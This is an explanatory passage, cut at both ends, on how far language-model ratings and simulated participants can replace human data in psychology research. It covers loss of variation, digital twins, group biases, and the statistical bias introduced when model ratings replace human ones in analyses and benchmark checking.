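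The models' poor estimates of how long people take to read a word aloud depended two to three times as much on word length as people's actual times did. The estimates depended hardly at all on the word's first sound, which affects people's measured times because some sounds take longer to become loud enough to register. Estimates copied from published data would have included that effect. Together, the results make recall unlikely as the main source of the ratings, although Kello and colleagues accept that published data may have played some part.

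### Twenty runs are not twenty people

Suppose twenty people rate how pleasant coriander tastes, from 1 to 7. Ten hate it and answer 1, and ten love it and answer 7. A researcher also asks a model the same question twenty times and gets 4 every time.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Number who answered 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty people | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Twenty runs of the model | 4 | 0 | 20 |

The model's mean matches the human mean exactly, so anyone comparing averages would count this item as a success. But a researcher with only the model's answers would conclude that people find coriander neither pleasant nor unpleasant, when nobody in the sample felt that way.

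A higher temperature won't necessarily help. If the model gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 3 and 5 a probability of 0.2 each, its answers will have a standard deviation of only 0.63. A thousand runs would then give a mean with a standard error of 0.02. That standard error measures how precisely the researcher knows the model's average answer, and more runs can't reduce the difference between that answer and people's.

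Even a model that answered 1 half the time and 7 the other half would not replace the twenty people. Someone who hates coriander leaves probably hates coriander chutney too, so the two ratings are correlated across people. But if each query to the model is separate, a 1 for the leaves doesn't make a 1 for the chutney more likely. The model's ratings would have the right spread on each item but not the correlation between items, which is often what a psychologist wants to study.

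*Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) was an early report of the loss of variation. It tested GPT-3.5 on studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated earlier psychology experiments.

### Several models as a panel

Researchers could also ask several different models, as they would ask several people. Whether this helps depends on how the models differ. One model's ratings might be higher overall than another's, or their ratings might differ only for particular words.

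Kriegmair and Wulff separated these possibilities using 74.9 million ratings. Ten open-weight models from several developers rated words on 14 dimensions, five times each. The analysis splits each rating into five parts:

rating = μ + τ + β + ι + ε

Here μ is the overall average, τ is how far the models as a group rate this word above or below μ, β is how far one model's ratings are generally above or below the group's, ι is that model's further deviation on this word, and ε is random variation between runs. Suppose the overall average for arousal is 4, and the models as a group rate "thunder" 2 points higher. One model generally rates words 0.5 higher than the group, but it usually rates "thunder" 0.7 lower than that would predict, and on this run its answer is 0.1 higher than usual. Its rating is 4 + 2 + 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.1 = 5.9.

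On average, agreement among the models about particular words (τ) accounted for 32.1 per cent of the variation, and the models' deviations on particular words (ι) accounted for 16.9 per cent. General habits and random variation made up the rest. A model's deviations on one dimension were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own deviations on the other 13 dimensions as from other models' deviations.

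A panel can therefore remove a lot of error. If a researcher averages enough runs to remove the random variation, the two percentages imply the following correlations with what the models agree on.

| Models averaged | Correlation with the models' shared ratings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.97 |

Most of the gain comes from the first five models. But the models' shared ratings can differ from people's. A model's ratings might correlate at 0.60 with people's, which is within the range that Kriegmair and Wulff found. If its deviations from the models' shared ratings are unrelated to human judgement, even an unlimited panel's ratings would correlate with people's at only about 0.60 / 0.81 = 0.74. Errors that all the models make, perhaps because they learned from much the same text, would remain.

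The pattern in the deviations is also a reason not to take ratings on every dimension from the same model. If a psychologist gets both concreteness and arousal ratings from one model, the model's deviations on the two may be related, which could create or distort a correlation between the dimensions. Panel averages reduce this risk.

However, a panel of models is no better than repeated runs of one model as a sample of human opinion. If ten models all answer 4 for coriander, their answers still don't show that people are split over it. Models disagree because developers built and trained them differently, and those differences need not resemble the differences among people. Kriegmair and Wulff compared the models with people's average ratings, so their results don't show whether models disagree about the same words as people do.

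### Digital twins

A more ambitious way to restore the variation is to give a model detailed information about a real person and have it answer as that person would. Researchers call the result a digital twin. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used digital twins of people from a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans. Each person had spent about two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences.

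Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of these people took part in 19 new studies on subjects including creativity, politics and privacy. The researchers then put each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt for GPT-4.1 and gave the model the same new questions. They compared the person and the twin on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article.

They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They also correlated the twins' answers with the people's, to find out whether people who scored high had twins that scored high.

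| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly above the 0.734 reached by a model with no information about the person, and random answers reached 0.629. Giving the model hundreds of the person's answers did not make it significantly more accurate than giving it their age, sex, income and eleven other demographic facts, though it did raise the correlation.

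Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins based on all the answers might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off in both cases, but only the second pair is in the right order.

The low correlation is partly due to the questions rather than the model. The researchers trained a standard statistical program on the same personal information and up to 650 people's answers to the new question, then used it to predict other people's answers. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had no answers to the new question, did about as well as the program did after training on 180 people. So people's answers to the 500 questions may reveal little about whether they will share an article.

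Changing the model did not help much either. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but the highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT.

A smaller study found a larger benefit from personal information. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which models used interviews with 54 people to predict their answers about new situations in healthcare, surveillance and housing. The interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 39.8 to 63.1 per cent. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 68.6 per cent, while people who answered again two weeks later gave the same answer 85.7 per cent of the time. Longer interviews didn't reliably help. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, fell from 61.8 to 59.0 per cent as the number of interview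 rounds grew.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins misrepresented people. The first is that the twins' answers were too alike, with a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also closer to those the model gave with no personal information (an average difference of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they were meant to copy (0.252). Some of the gap between these two differences is unavoidable, because people are not perfectly consistent and two sets of answers from one model share its tendencies.

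The twins also relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closest to those of twins based only on demographics, with a difference of 0.132. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes this as answering as an average "woman" instead of as a particular woman.

A third problem is that accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

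The twins' answers also expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts' answers did, less objection to hiring by algorithm, and less concern that targeted advertising is intrusive. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group involved in the work, reports that richer descriptions of a person made simulated answers more progressive.

Finally, the twins were too rational and knew too much. They tended to answer questions with correct answers perfectly. They also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes people favour the option it resembles. The default effect is the tendency to stay with a preselected option. Twins showed it strongly in a classic published experiment, but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the published result was in the training data.

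Researchers who produce norms need averages, so they could tolerate poor predictions of individuals. But the twins' averages were also off, by 0.352 human standard deviations on a typical outcome, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly the error to expect from a sample of ten people. For a single new question, a few dozen human participants would therefore usually give a better average than nearly two thousand twins.

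### Whose average?

Even when a prompt names no group, a model may match some groups' judgements better than others', so researchers have to compare its ratings with those of each group separately.

Comparing a model's agreement with different groups needs care, because a small group's average is noisier. Suppose two raters' ratings typically correlate at 0.3, and a dataset has twenty younger raters per word but only five older ones. By the formula for averaging raters, a model that gave both groups' true averages perfectly would correlate at 0.95 with the younger raters' average and 0.83 with the older raters' average. Someone who overlooked the group sizes would wrongly conclude that the model matches younger people's judgements better.

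There is some evidence that a model's answers match people's more closely in some countries than in others. *Beyond WEIRD* compared survey answers from people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with those of synthetic participants created with GPT-4. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The synthetic answers were reasonably similar to people's in all three countries, but the correlations tended to be weaker for the two Gulf states.

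The language of a model's training text may affect whose judgement it gives. As an illustration rather than an experimental result, Lin expects that a model trained only on English or traditional Chinese text would complete "Mao Zedong was" more negatively than one trained only on simplified Chinese text. Models' ratings are also sometimes worse outside English, as with GPT-3.5-turbo's familiarity ratings of Italian metaphors, but the low correlation could arise just as easily because the model is weaker in Italian as because it rates the metaphors as an English speaker would. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by testing whether the model's ratings of Italian items err towards English speakers' ratings of the translations.

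The evidence on age is more reassuring, but limited. In one of Dillion and colleagues' datasets, GPT-3.5's moral ratings closely matched those of every age group. But if the scenarios in that dataset were mostly clear-cut, the age groups may hardly have differed from one another.

A model told to answer as a member of a group may also misrepresent that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) state their conclusion in the title of *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. Peng and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that models' answers vary too little and that a model told to imitate a group tends to give stereotypical answers.

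The Pew Research Center, which runs large opinion polls, similarly found that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

A model can exaggerate the differences between groups while understating the differences within them. Suppose older people's ratings of a word range from 2 to 6 and average 4, while younger people's range from 3 to 7 and average 5. A model might answer 3 for every older person and 6 for every younger one. This would triple the difference between the groups and remove all the disagreement within them. A researcher who wants norms for older adults would do better to collect ratings from some older adults than to add "you are 70 years old" to the prompt.

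### False confidence in how far findings apply

Supporters of stand-ins hope that models will let psychologists study more kinds of people in more situations. Crockett and Messeri (2025), in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, argue that stand-ins will instead narrow the field while leading researchers to believe that their findings apply more widely than they do.

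*Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (Nautilus, 2026) argues that, even before language models, cheap online platforms led psychologists to prefer tasks that people can do at a computer and to neglect others. Researchers now check models against data from those same tasks. Close agreement therefore shows that a model predicts what online participants do on a screen, but researchers can mistake it for evidence about people in general.

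*How did we come to expect so much from AI machines* (Ross, 2026) reports an example that Crockett gave in a talk. In a common test of generosity, people receive $10 and decide how much to share with an anonymous stranger. Researchers might use a model to predict these choices very well and still learn nothing about who would spend a weekend helping a neighbour move house.

The *Nautilus* essay adds an example from its writer's time in graduate school, when the writer's group tracked people's eye movements as they followed spoken instructions to handle real objects. Almost nobody had studied how language guides the eyes, so a model would have had no relevant data to draw on. The writer fears that researchers who rely on models to choose promising experiments will pass over work like this.

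*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* replies that this critique is "correct but incomplete". Research with people is already narrow for reasons unrelated to AI. Studies across cultures are expensive, some communities are hard to recruit by the usual methods, and nobody can question people from the past. The reply distinguishes using models to replace participants from using them to make it easier to study a wider range of people, with the results checked against human data.

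The reply is right that human raters are often a poor sample. Many norms come from students or paid online workers, and a model that closely matches those norms may be no narrower than they are. But a published study can report who its raters were, and another team can repeat it with different people. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the people whose writing trained GPT-4, because the company has not disclosed its training data (Crockett, 2026, *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*).

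Human checks also work only for groups that researchers can reach. A psychologist who can recruit fifty speakers of a little-studied language can use their ratings to test a model and correct it. No one can collect ratings from people who were reading in 1850, so a model's estimates of their ratings would be guesses of unknown accuracy.

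## What happens to a study's findings when model ratings replace human ones

Even when checks show that a model's ratings agree closely with human ones, using them can change a study's findings, such as whether children learn iconic words earlier or whether people understand familiar phrases faster. Whether a finding changes depends on which items the model gets wrong.

### Errors that follow the predictor

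Suppose a psychologist wants to know how iconicity changes with the age at which children learn a word. The usual method is linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data. The slope of the line is the average change in the rating for each extra year. With x for the age and h for the human rating,

slope = Cov(x, h) / Var(x)

Var(x) is the variance of the ages, which measures how widely they spread. Cov(x, h) is the covariance of the ages and the ratings, which is positive if words learned later tend to have higher ratings and negative if they tend to have lower ones.

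Now the psychologist uses a model's ratings instead. Each one equals the human rating plus an error, e, so

slope with model ratings = Cov(x, h + e) / Var(x) = Cov(x, h) / Var(x) + Cov(x, e) / Var(x)

The first term is the slope that human ratings would give, and the second is the bias. If the model's errors are uncorrelated with age, the bias is zero and the errors only make the estimate less precise. If the model rates early words too high and late words too low, the bias is negative, and adding more words won't remove it.

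Here are invented ratings for eight words, four learned at age 4 and four at age 8.

| Age learned | Human ratings | Human mean | Model ratings | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4.0 | 2.5, 3.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4.0 | 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 3.5 |

The model's ratings correlate with the human ratings at 0.95. But iconicity is unrelated to age in the human ratings, while in the model's ratings it falls by one point over four years. The formula gives the same result, since dividing the covariance between age and error (−1) by the variance of age (4) gives a bias of −0.25 points per year.

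A correlation of r between model and human ratings limits how large a false difference between two groups of words can be. If the groups are equally large and have the same average human rating, and the model's errors are unrelated to the human ratings, the false difference is largest when the errors depend only on which group a word is in. It then equals 2√(1/r² − 1) standard deviations of the human ratings.

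| Correlation with human ratings | Largest false difference between the groups |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 1.50 |
| 0.70 | 2.04 |

Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large, so a model whose ratings correlate at 0.90 with human ratings could produce a large effect where the human ratings show none. Real errors rarely correlate this strongly with a single predictor, but the 0.90 correlation doesn't rule it out.

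A model's errors sometimes correlate with a predictor. GPT-4o's arousal ratings, for instance, were linked to the age at which children learn a word, although people's were not. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) found in *Overstating attitudes ignoring networks LLM biases in simulating misinformation susceptibility* that simulated answers to surveys about misinformation consistently overstated the link between believing a false claim and sharing it. Regressions on the simulated answers gave too much weight to people's attitudes and behaviour and little to their personal networks. They also explained much more of the variation than regressions on human answers did, which a researcher without the human data might have taken as a sign of a good theory.

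A compressed scale causes a different bias, because the model's errors then correlate with the human ratings. If a model's ratings span only a third of the human range but are otherwise perfect, every slope in a regression predicting those ratings shrinks to a third of its size.

A researcher who has human ratings for some of the words can measure the bias by subtracting each human rating from the model's and running the regression on the differences. The slope equals the bias, and the regression also gives its standard error.

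### When the model's rating is the predictor

The consequences change when the rating is used to predict something else, such as how quickly people respond to a phrase. With y for the response time, the slope is

slope = [Cov(h, y) + Cov(e, y)] / Var(h + e)

When ratings are used to predict response times, the slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the ratings. If the model's errors are unrelated to both the human ratings and the response times, they increase the variance but leave the covariance unchanged. The slope then shrinks to r² times what it would be with human ratings, where r is the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones. Suppose people respond 20 milliseconds faster for each extra point of familiarity. With ratings from a model whose correlation is 0.95, the estimate would be about 18 milliseconds, and with a correlation of 0.70 it would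 be about 10. Random error therefore weakens the estimated effect when the rating is the predictor, although it doesn't bias the estimate when the rating is the outcome.

A compressed scale now raises the estimate instead of lowering it. If the model's ratings span a third of the human range, one point on its scale equals three on the human scale, and the estimate rises from 20 milliseconds per point to 60.

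Psychologists also use ratings to match lists of words, but random error in the ratings leaves some of the original difference between the lists. Suppose animate words are on average one point more concrete than object words, and a model's ratings correlate at 0.90 with people's within each kind. To match the lists, the researcher has to pick unusually concrete object words and unusually abstract animate ones. The model's ratings are wrong for some of these words, so the matched lists will still differ on average by (1 − 0.90²) × 1, or about 0.19 points, on the human scale. Human norms are noisy too, but with a reliability of 0.95 the remaining difference would be only 0.05 points.

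### Rerunning three analyses with GPT-4's ratings

The formulas show what can go wrong. To find out what does go wrong, Trott reran statistical analyses with GPT-4's ratings in place of human ones, a method called substitution analysis. A change in a coefficient's sign would reverse a conclusion, while a change in its size might matter less. (A coefficient is the slope for one predictor when the regression includes several.)

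| What GPT-4 rated | Role in the regression | Changes of sign | Significant changes of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iconicity of words | Outcome | None | 3 of 8 predictors |
| Relatedness of a word's meanings in two sentences | Outcome | None | 4 of 5 predictors |
| Sensory and bodily associations | Predictor | None | None (p = 0.07) |

In the iconicity analysis, three coefficients changed, those for a word's frequency, the age at which people learn it and how much sensory experience it evokes. Two of these bear on theories of how children learn words. The human and model ratings lead to the same conclusion about whether iconic words are learned earlier, but to different estimates of how strong that relation is.

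The relatedness analysis illustrates the bias formula. GPT-4 overestimates how related a word's different meanings are, so its errors correlate with one of the predictors, whether the two sentences use the word in the same sense. As the formula implies, that predictor had a smaller effect on GPT-4's ratings than on people's. All four significant changes were in this direction, so a theory that the mind draws sharp boundaries between a word's meanings would get less support from GPT-4's ratings than from people's.

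For the third analysis, Trott used the ratings of the senses and body parts to calculate how far apart two uses of a word are, and then used that distance to predict human ratings of relatedness. The coefficient was −3.42 with human ratings of the senses and body and −2.36 with GPT-4's, a drop of 31 per cent. Trott tested the difference by dividing it by the combined standard error:

z = (−3.42 + 2.36) / √(0.483² + 0.341²) = −1.8

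This is just below the usual threshold of 1.96. But the test assumes the two estimates came from separate samples. Both came from the same sentences, so the test may miss a real difference.

The regression's predictors explained almost the same share of the variation with human ratings of the senses and body (71.9 per cent) as with GPT-4's (71.8 per cent). Other predictors accounted for most of this, so the overall fit would have been good even if GPT-4's ratings had been a poor substitute.

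One correlation changed direction when GPT-4's ratings replaced human ones. Trott correlated each of the nine Glasgow dimensions with the other eight, both in people's ratings and in GPT-4's. The two sets of correlations were broadly similar (r = 0.65), but valence and arousal correlated at 0.31 in the human ratings and at −0.16 in GPT-4's. People tended to rate exciting words as more pleasant, while GPT-4 tended to rate them as slightly less pleasant. The correlation between a word's dominance and the size of the thing it names kept its sign but rose from 0.09 in the human ratings to 0.38 in GPT-4's.

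GPT-4's ratings of valence and arousal each agreed with people's fairly well. The relation between them could still reverse because, when both ratings come from a model, errors enter in three ways. With v for valence and a for arousal,

Cov(v + e₁, a + e₂) = Cov(v, a) + Cov(v, e₂) + Cov(e₁, a) + Cov(e₁, e₂)

The second term would be negative if, for example, GPT-4 rated words like "bomb" as more exciting than people do and words like "party" as less exciting. A psychologist studying how two dimensions are related should therefore check that relation against human ratings, even if each dimension has passed its own check.

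### Metaphors, response times and brain activity

Trott compared ratings with other ratings. Mangiaterra and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings could predict how quickly people respond to a metaphor and how their brains react to it.

The 687 metaphors, such as "sarcasm is a knife", came from earlier studies, 469 in Italian and 218 in English. People had rated them for familiarity, imageability, or comprehensibility, meaning how natural the expression seems. The table gives rank correlations between these human ratings and the ratings from models used through the programming interface.

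| Property | Language | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | English | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Familiarity | English | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Familiarity | Italian | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Imageability | English | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Imageability | Italian | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

These correlations are lower than most of those for single words. The same models reached correlations of at least 0.96 for the comprehensibility of English sentences that were either literal or nonsensical, so they could easily distinguish sense from nonsense and matched human ratings less closely only for the cases in between. They also tended to rate well-worn metaphors as less familiar than people did.

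GPT-4o's familiarity ratings correlated somewhat less strongly with people's for metaphors about body parts, such as "those biceps are stones" (0.65), than for metaphors about objects, such as "that house is a jewel" (0.71). The gap was wider for GPT-4o-mini, with correlations of 0.37 for body parts and 0.51 for objects. GPT-4o's correlation with people was also higher for metaphors that rest on a psychological likeness, such as "parents are shields" (0.77), than for those that rest on a physical one (0.60).

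Mangiaterra and colleagues attribute this pattern to the models' lack of perceptual experience, but the evidence for that is thin. With only 32 metaphors about objects and 32 about body parts, chance could easily produce a gap between 0.71 and 0.65. Even the gap between 0.77 and 0.60, with 62 metaphors of each kind, falls just short of significance on a standard test. Metaphors based on movement were also among the easiest for GPT-4o, at 0.71, though they ought to be hard for a system without a body.

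The researchers also had response times for the 64 metaphors about objects and body parts. People had decided under time pressure whether each expression made sense, and they responded faster to more familiar ones. The table shows how well different familiarity ratings predicted those times.

| Source of the ratings | Slope | Slope divided by its standard error (t) | AIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
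| People | −0.046 | −7.09 | 1329 |
| GPT-4o | −0.038 | −6.92 | 1331 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.044 | −5.46 | 1347 |

AIC measures how well a regression fits the data, and a difference of 2 is negligible, so GPT-4o's ratings predicted response times about as well as human ratings did. GPT-4o-mini's ratings did slightly worse, and when the researchers analysed the two kinds of metaphor separately, its ratings predicted response times only for metaphors about objects. Ratings from GPT-3.5-turbo, or from GPT-4o-mini through the ChatGPT window, did not predict response times.

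GPT-4o's ratings predicted response times better than their agreement with human ratings would suggest. If they were related to response times only through what they share with human ratings, the relation should have been about a third weaker than it was for human ratings. GPT-4o's ratings probably also reflect something else that affects response speed, perhaps how common the words are. A model can therefore predict behaviour better than its correlation with human ratings implies, although 64 metaphors are too few to be sure.

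The brain data came from an earlier study of 128 Italian metaphors. About 400 milliseconds after people read a word, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative voltage called the N400, which reflects early processing of meaning. The N400 is smaller for familiar metaphors. At electrodes towards the back of the head, GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted the N400 with a slope of 0.57, compared with 0.95 for human ratings. At the front, human ratings predicted it but none of the models' ratings did.

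People's imageability ratings predicted the N400 at both sites, but no model's ratings predicted it at either. In Italian, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with people's for both familiarity and imageability, so the correlation did not indicate which of the two findings would hold with model ratings.

Losing the effect of imageability is less serious than it sounds, because the effect wasn't robust with human ratings either. It was not significant when the researchers used the original study's fuller regression, which also included ratings such as how metaphorical each expression is. An effect that fragile could easily disappear with any substitute for human ratings. In a second set of brain data, familiarity had no significant effect with either human or model ratings.

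Contamination can't easily explain the successes, because the human ratings for all the metaphors that had response-time or brain data went online only after the models' training data ended.

### Predicting whole experiments

A model can also supply all the answers in an experiment. The researcher describes a participant to the model, gives it the materials from one condition and asks the experiment's questions. The difference between the simulated answers in two conditions is the predicted effect.

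*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. All were preregistered, meaning that the researchers had published their plans before collecting data. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with 476 real effects. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90, so GPT-4 can't have done well merely by remembering results.

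*Nature* published the final version in 2026, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions were again strongly correlated with the real effects, including for studies that were not public when its training data ended. They were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people, but they were consistently too large, at around twice the real size according to Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology. GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants. Combining its predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone.

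The high correlation does not reveal this exaggeration, which would lead anyone who used the predictions to plan a study to recruit too few people. Suppose GPT-4 predicts a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. A researcher would need about 98 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the real difference is 0.2, a study of that size has only about a 29 per cent chance of detecting it, and the researcher would need about 392 people per group to reach 80 per cent.

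The 70 experiments also covered many topics, so a forecaster could do fairly well by knowing which kinds of experiment tend to have large effects. Choosing among similar treatments is harder. The *Nature* study also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, very large experiments that compare many treatments at once. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the 606 effects in these studies, but still about as strongly as experts' pooled forecasts did.

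Halving GPT-4's predictions isn't a reliable correction, because models don't always double effects. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (2026) used an archive of tests in which a website had tried different headlines for its articles. The researchers had gpt-4o-mini predict how often a typical user would click on each headline. The headline effect estimated from these predictions was only 39 per cent of the real one.

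Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, study when researchers can recover the effect on humans from a model's answers. In a simple case of the bias formula, where x is 0 for one condition and 1 for the other, the bias is the model's average error in the second condition minus its average error in the first. Suppose people click on 1.0 per cent of plain headlines and 1.5 per cent of dramatic ones, and a model predicts 3.0 and 3.5 per cent. Both predictions are 2 percentage points too high, so the errors cancel and the estimated effect is correct, at 0.5 points. If the model instead predicts 1.2 and 1.4 per cent, each prediction is much closer to the truth, but the estimated effect is only 0.2 points, less than half its real size.

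Further training may help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments. This improved the models' predictions even for studies that were not in the training data.

### Counting successful replications

Other researchers count how often a model reproduces a published result. In the best-known attempt, Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of main effects but only 47 per cent of interactions. Another summary, discussed below, gives ranges of 73 to 81 per cent for main effects and 46 to 63 per cent for interactions.

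A main effect is an overall difference, for example that people who read a message become more willing to recycle. An interaction is a difference between differences, for example that the message works on young people but not on old ones. An interaction depends on four averages rather than two, so there are more places where errors can occur. Many psychological theories predict interactions because they describe when or for whom something works.

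The success rate for main effects is hard to interpret by itself. Some of the original findings may have been flukes, which a model should not reproduce, and a model that found an effect in every experiment would score 100 per cent. GPT-4 often produced significant results where the original study had found none, and its effects tended to be larger than people's. Researchers can also simulate as many participants as their budget allows, and with enough of them even a tiny bias becomes statistically significant.

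*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, April 2026) examines a single experiment more closely, using newer models. In the original experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. For 244 of these people, each headline carried a label, such as "Unverified", that gave an AI system's assessment of its accuracy. Hoq and Weninger gave three models a description of each participant's politics and, where known, age, gender and education. The models then rated the same headlines under the same conditions, and the researchers analysed both sets of ratings with the same statistical methods.

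| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra points for headlines from one's own side over the other side's | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Variation explained by the labels | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| Correlation with people's changes in rating | | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The last row compares how much the labels changed the ratings in 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label.

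A researcher using any of the three models would have correctly concluded that labels affect ratings. GPT-5.2's effects were also close in size to people's. Llama, a very small model, showed no political bias and reacted very strongly to the labels. Part of that 16.8 per cent may be a side effect of the method. The models ran at temperature 0, so their ratings lacked much of the personal variation in people's ratings, and an effect of the same size explains a larger share of the total when there is less variation from other sources.

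Gemma's and GPT-5.2's ratings correlated almost equally well with human ratings, but Gemma's showed only about a third of the human gap between the two political sides. Llama's correlation of 0.72 would pass Conde and colleagues' rule of thumb for ratings, but using its ratings would have made two of the experiment's main results badly wrong.

Replacing people with GPT-5.2 in other experiments of this sort would still be risky. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes this approach as "validate-then-simulate". Researchers show that a model reproduces known results in a related setting, then treat its answers as interchangeable with people's in a new one. But the bias formula shows that the bias depends on how the model's errors relate to the particular predictor under study, and a new experiment has a new predictor. GPT-5.2's errors were nearly unrelated to credibility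 labels, but they might still be related to whether a headline comes from a famous newspaper, for example. Methods that correct for bias therefore rely on human answers from the new study itself.

### When a model chooses the test items

Researchers can also affect a finding before they collect any data if they use a model to select the study's items. This is a particular problem when the study is about models, because the model used to check the items may share the weaknesses of the models being tested.

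Tang and Qu used tests of grammar to demonstrate the problem in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (November 2026). Each item in these tests is a pair of sentences, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Test writers usually have people check the pairs, since native speakers don't always share the writers' intuitions. For example, one English test counts "James is pleasant to flee from" as acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" as unacceptable, but only half of the people asked preferred the first.

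Tang and Qu had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna do the checking instead. They used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12. When choosing the better sentence in the English pairs, the models agreed with the human majority 94 to 95 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they did poorly at finding bad pairs, which is the purpose of checking. Of the 19 English pairs whose intended answer people did not support, each model found between 9 and 20 per cent, while a single person found 47 per cent. Since most pairs are fine, a checker can reach high agreement by almost always choosing the intended answer.

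When the models instead rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, they found more of the bad pairs but also rejected many good ones. The good pairs that Gemini's ratings rejected were also harder for other models. Tang and Qu gave the tests to ten small open-weight models and looked only at pairs that most people had judged as intended. The ten models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that Gemini's ratings had rejected than on those they had accepted.

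Using one model to check a test can raise another model's score. Suppose a test has 100 good items and a model gets 80 right. A second model, asked to check the test, rejects 15 items, including 10 of the 20 that the first model got wrong. The first model now gets 75 of the remaining 85 right, so its score rises from 80 to 88 per cent although the model has not changed. In Tang and Qu's data, removing the pairs that Gemini rejected raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while removing the same number at random made no difference.

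Some of this would happen with human checkers too, because pairs that people disagree about tend to be hard for models. The ten models' accuracy was also 13.7 points lower on pairs that a single person rejected but others supported. But every model checker produced a larger gap than one person did. On the French test, all ten models scored higher when Gemini filtered the pairs than when people did, by 3.4 points on average. On the English test, where Gemini rejected only 31 pairs, the average score was the same either way. Tang and Qu then repeated the study in Dutch with all their methods fixed in advance, and the pairs Gemini rejected were again harder, by 13.4 points.

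The ranking of the ten models barely changed. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better at grammar would lose little by having a model check the test. Psychologists who want to know how closely models match people face a greater risk, because the filter removes items on which models and people differ. If a model had screened Schröder and colleagues' moral scenarios and rejected the one about shaving a local elder as badly worded, the study would have lost an item that people could judge and the models got wrong.

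## Combining model ratings with a smaller set of human ratings

If a model's errors are related to a predictor, having the model rate more items doesn't remove the resulting bias. Researchers can correct for it by having people rate some of the items too, which shows how far off the model is. In this correction, called rectification, the model rates every item and people rate a random sample of them. The researcher then calculates the average difference between the two sets of ratings in the sample (human minus model) and adds it to the model's overall average.

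### Correcting an average

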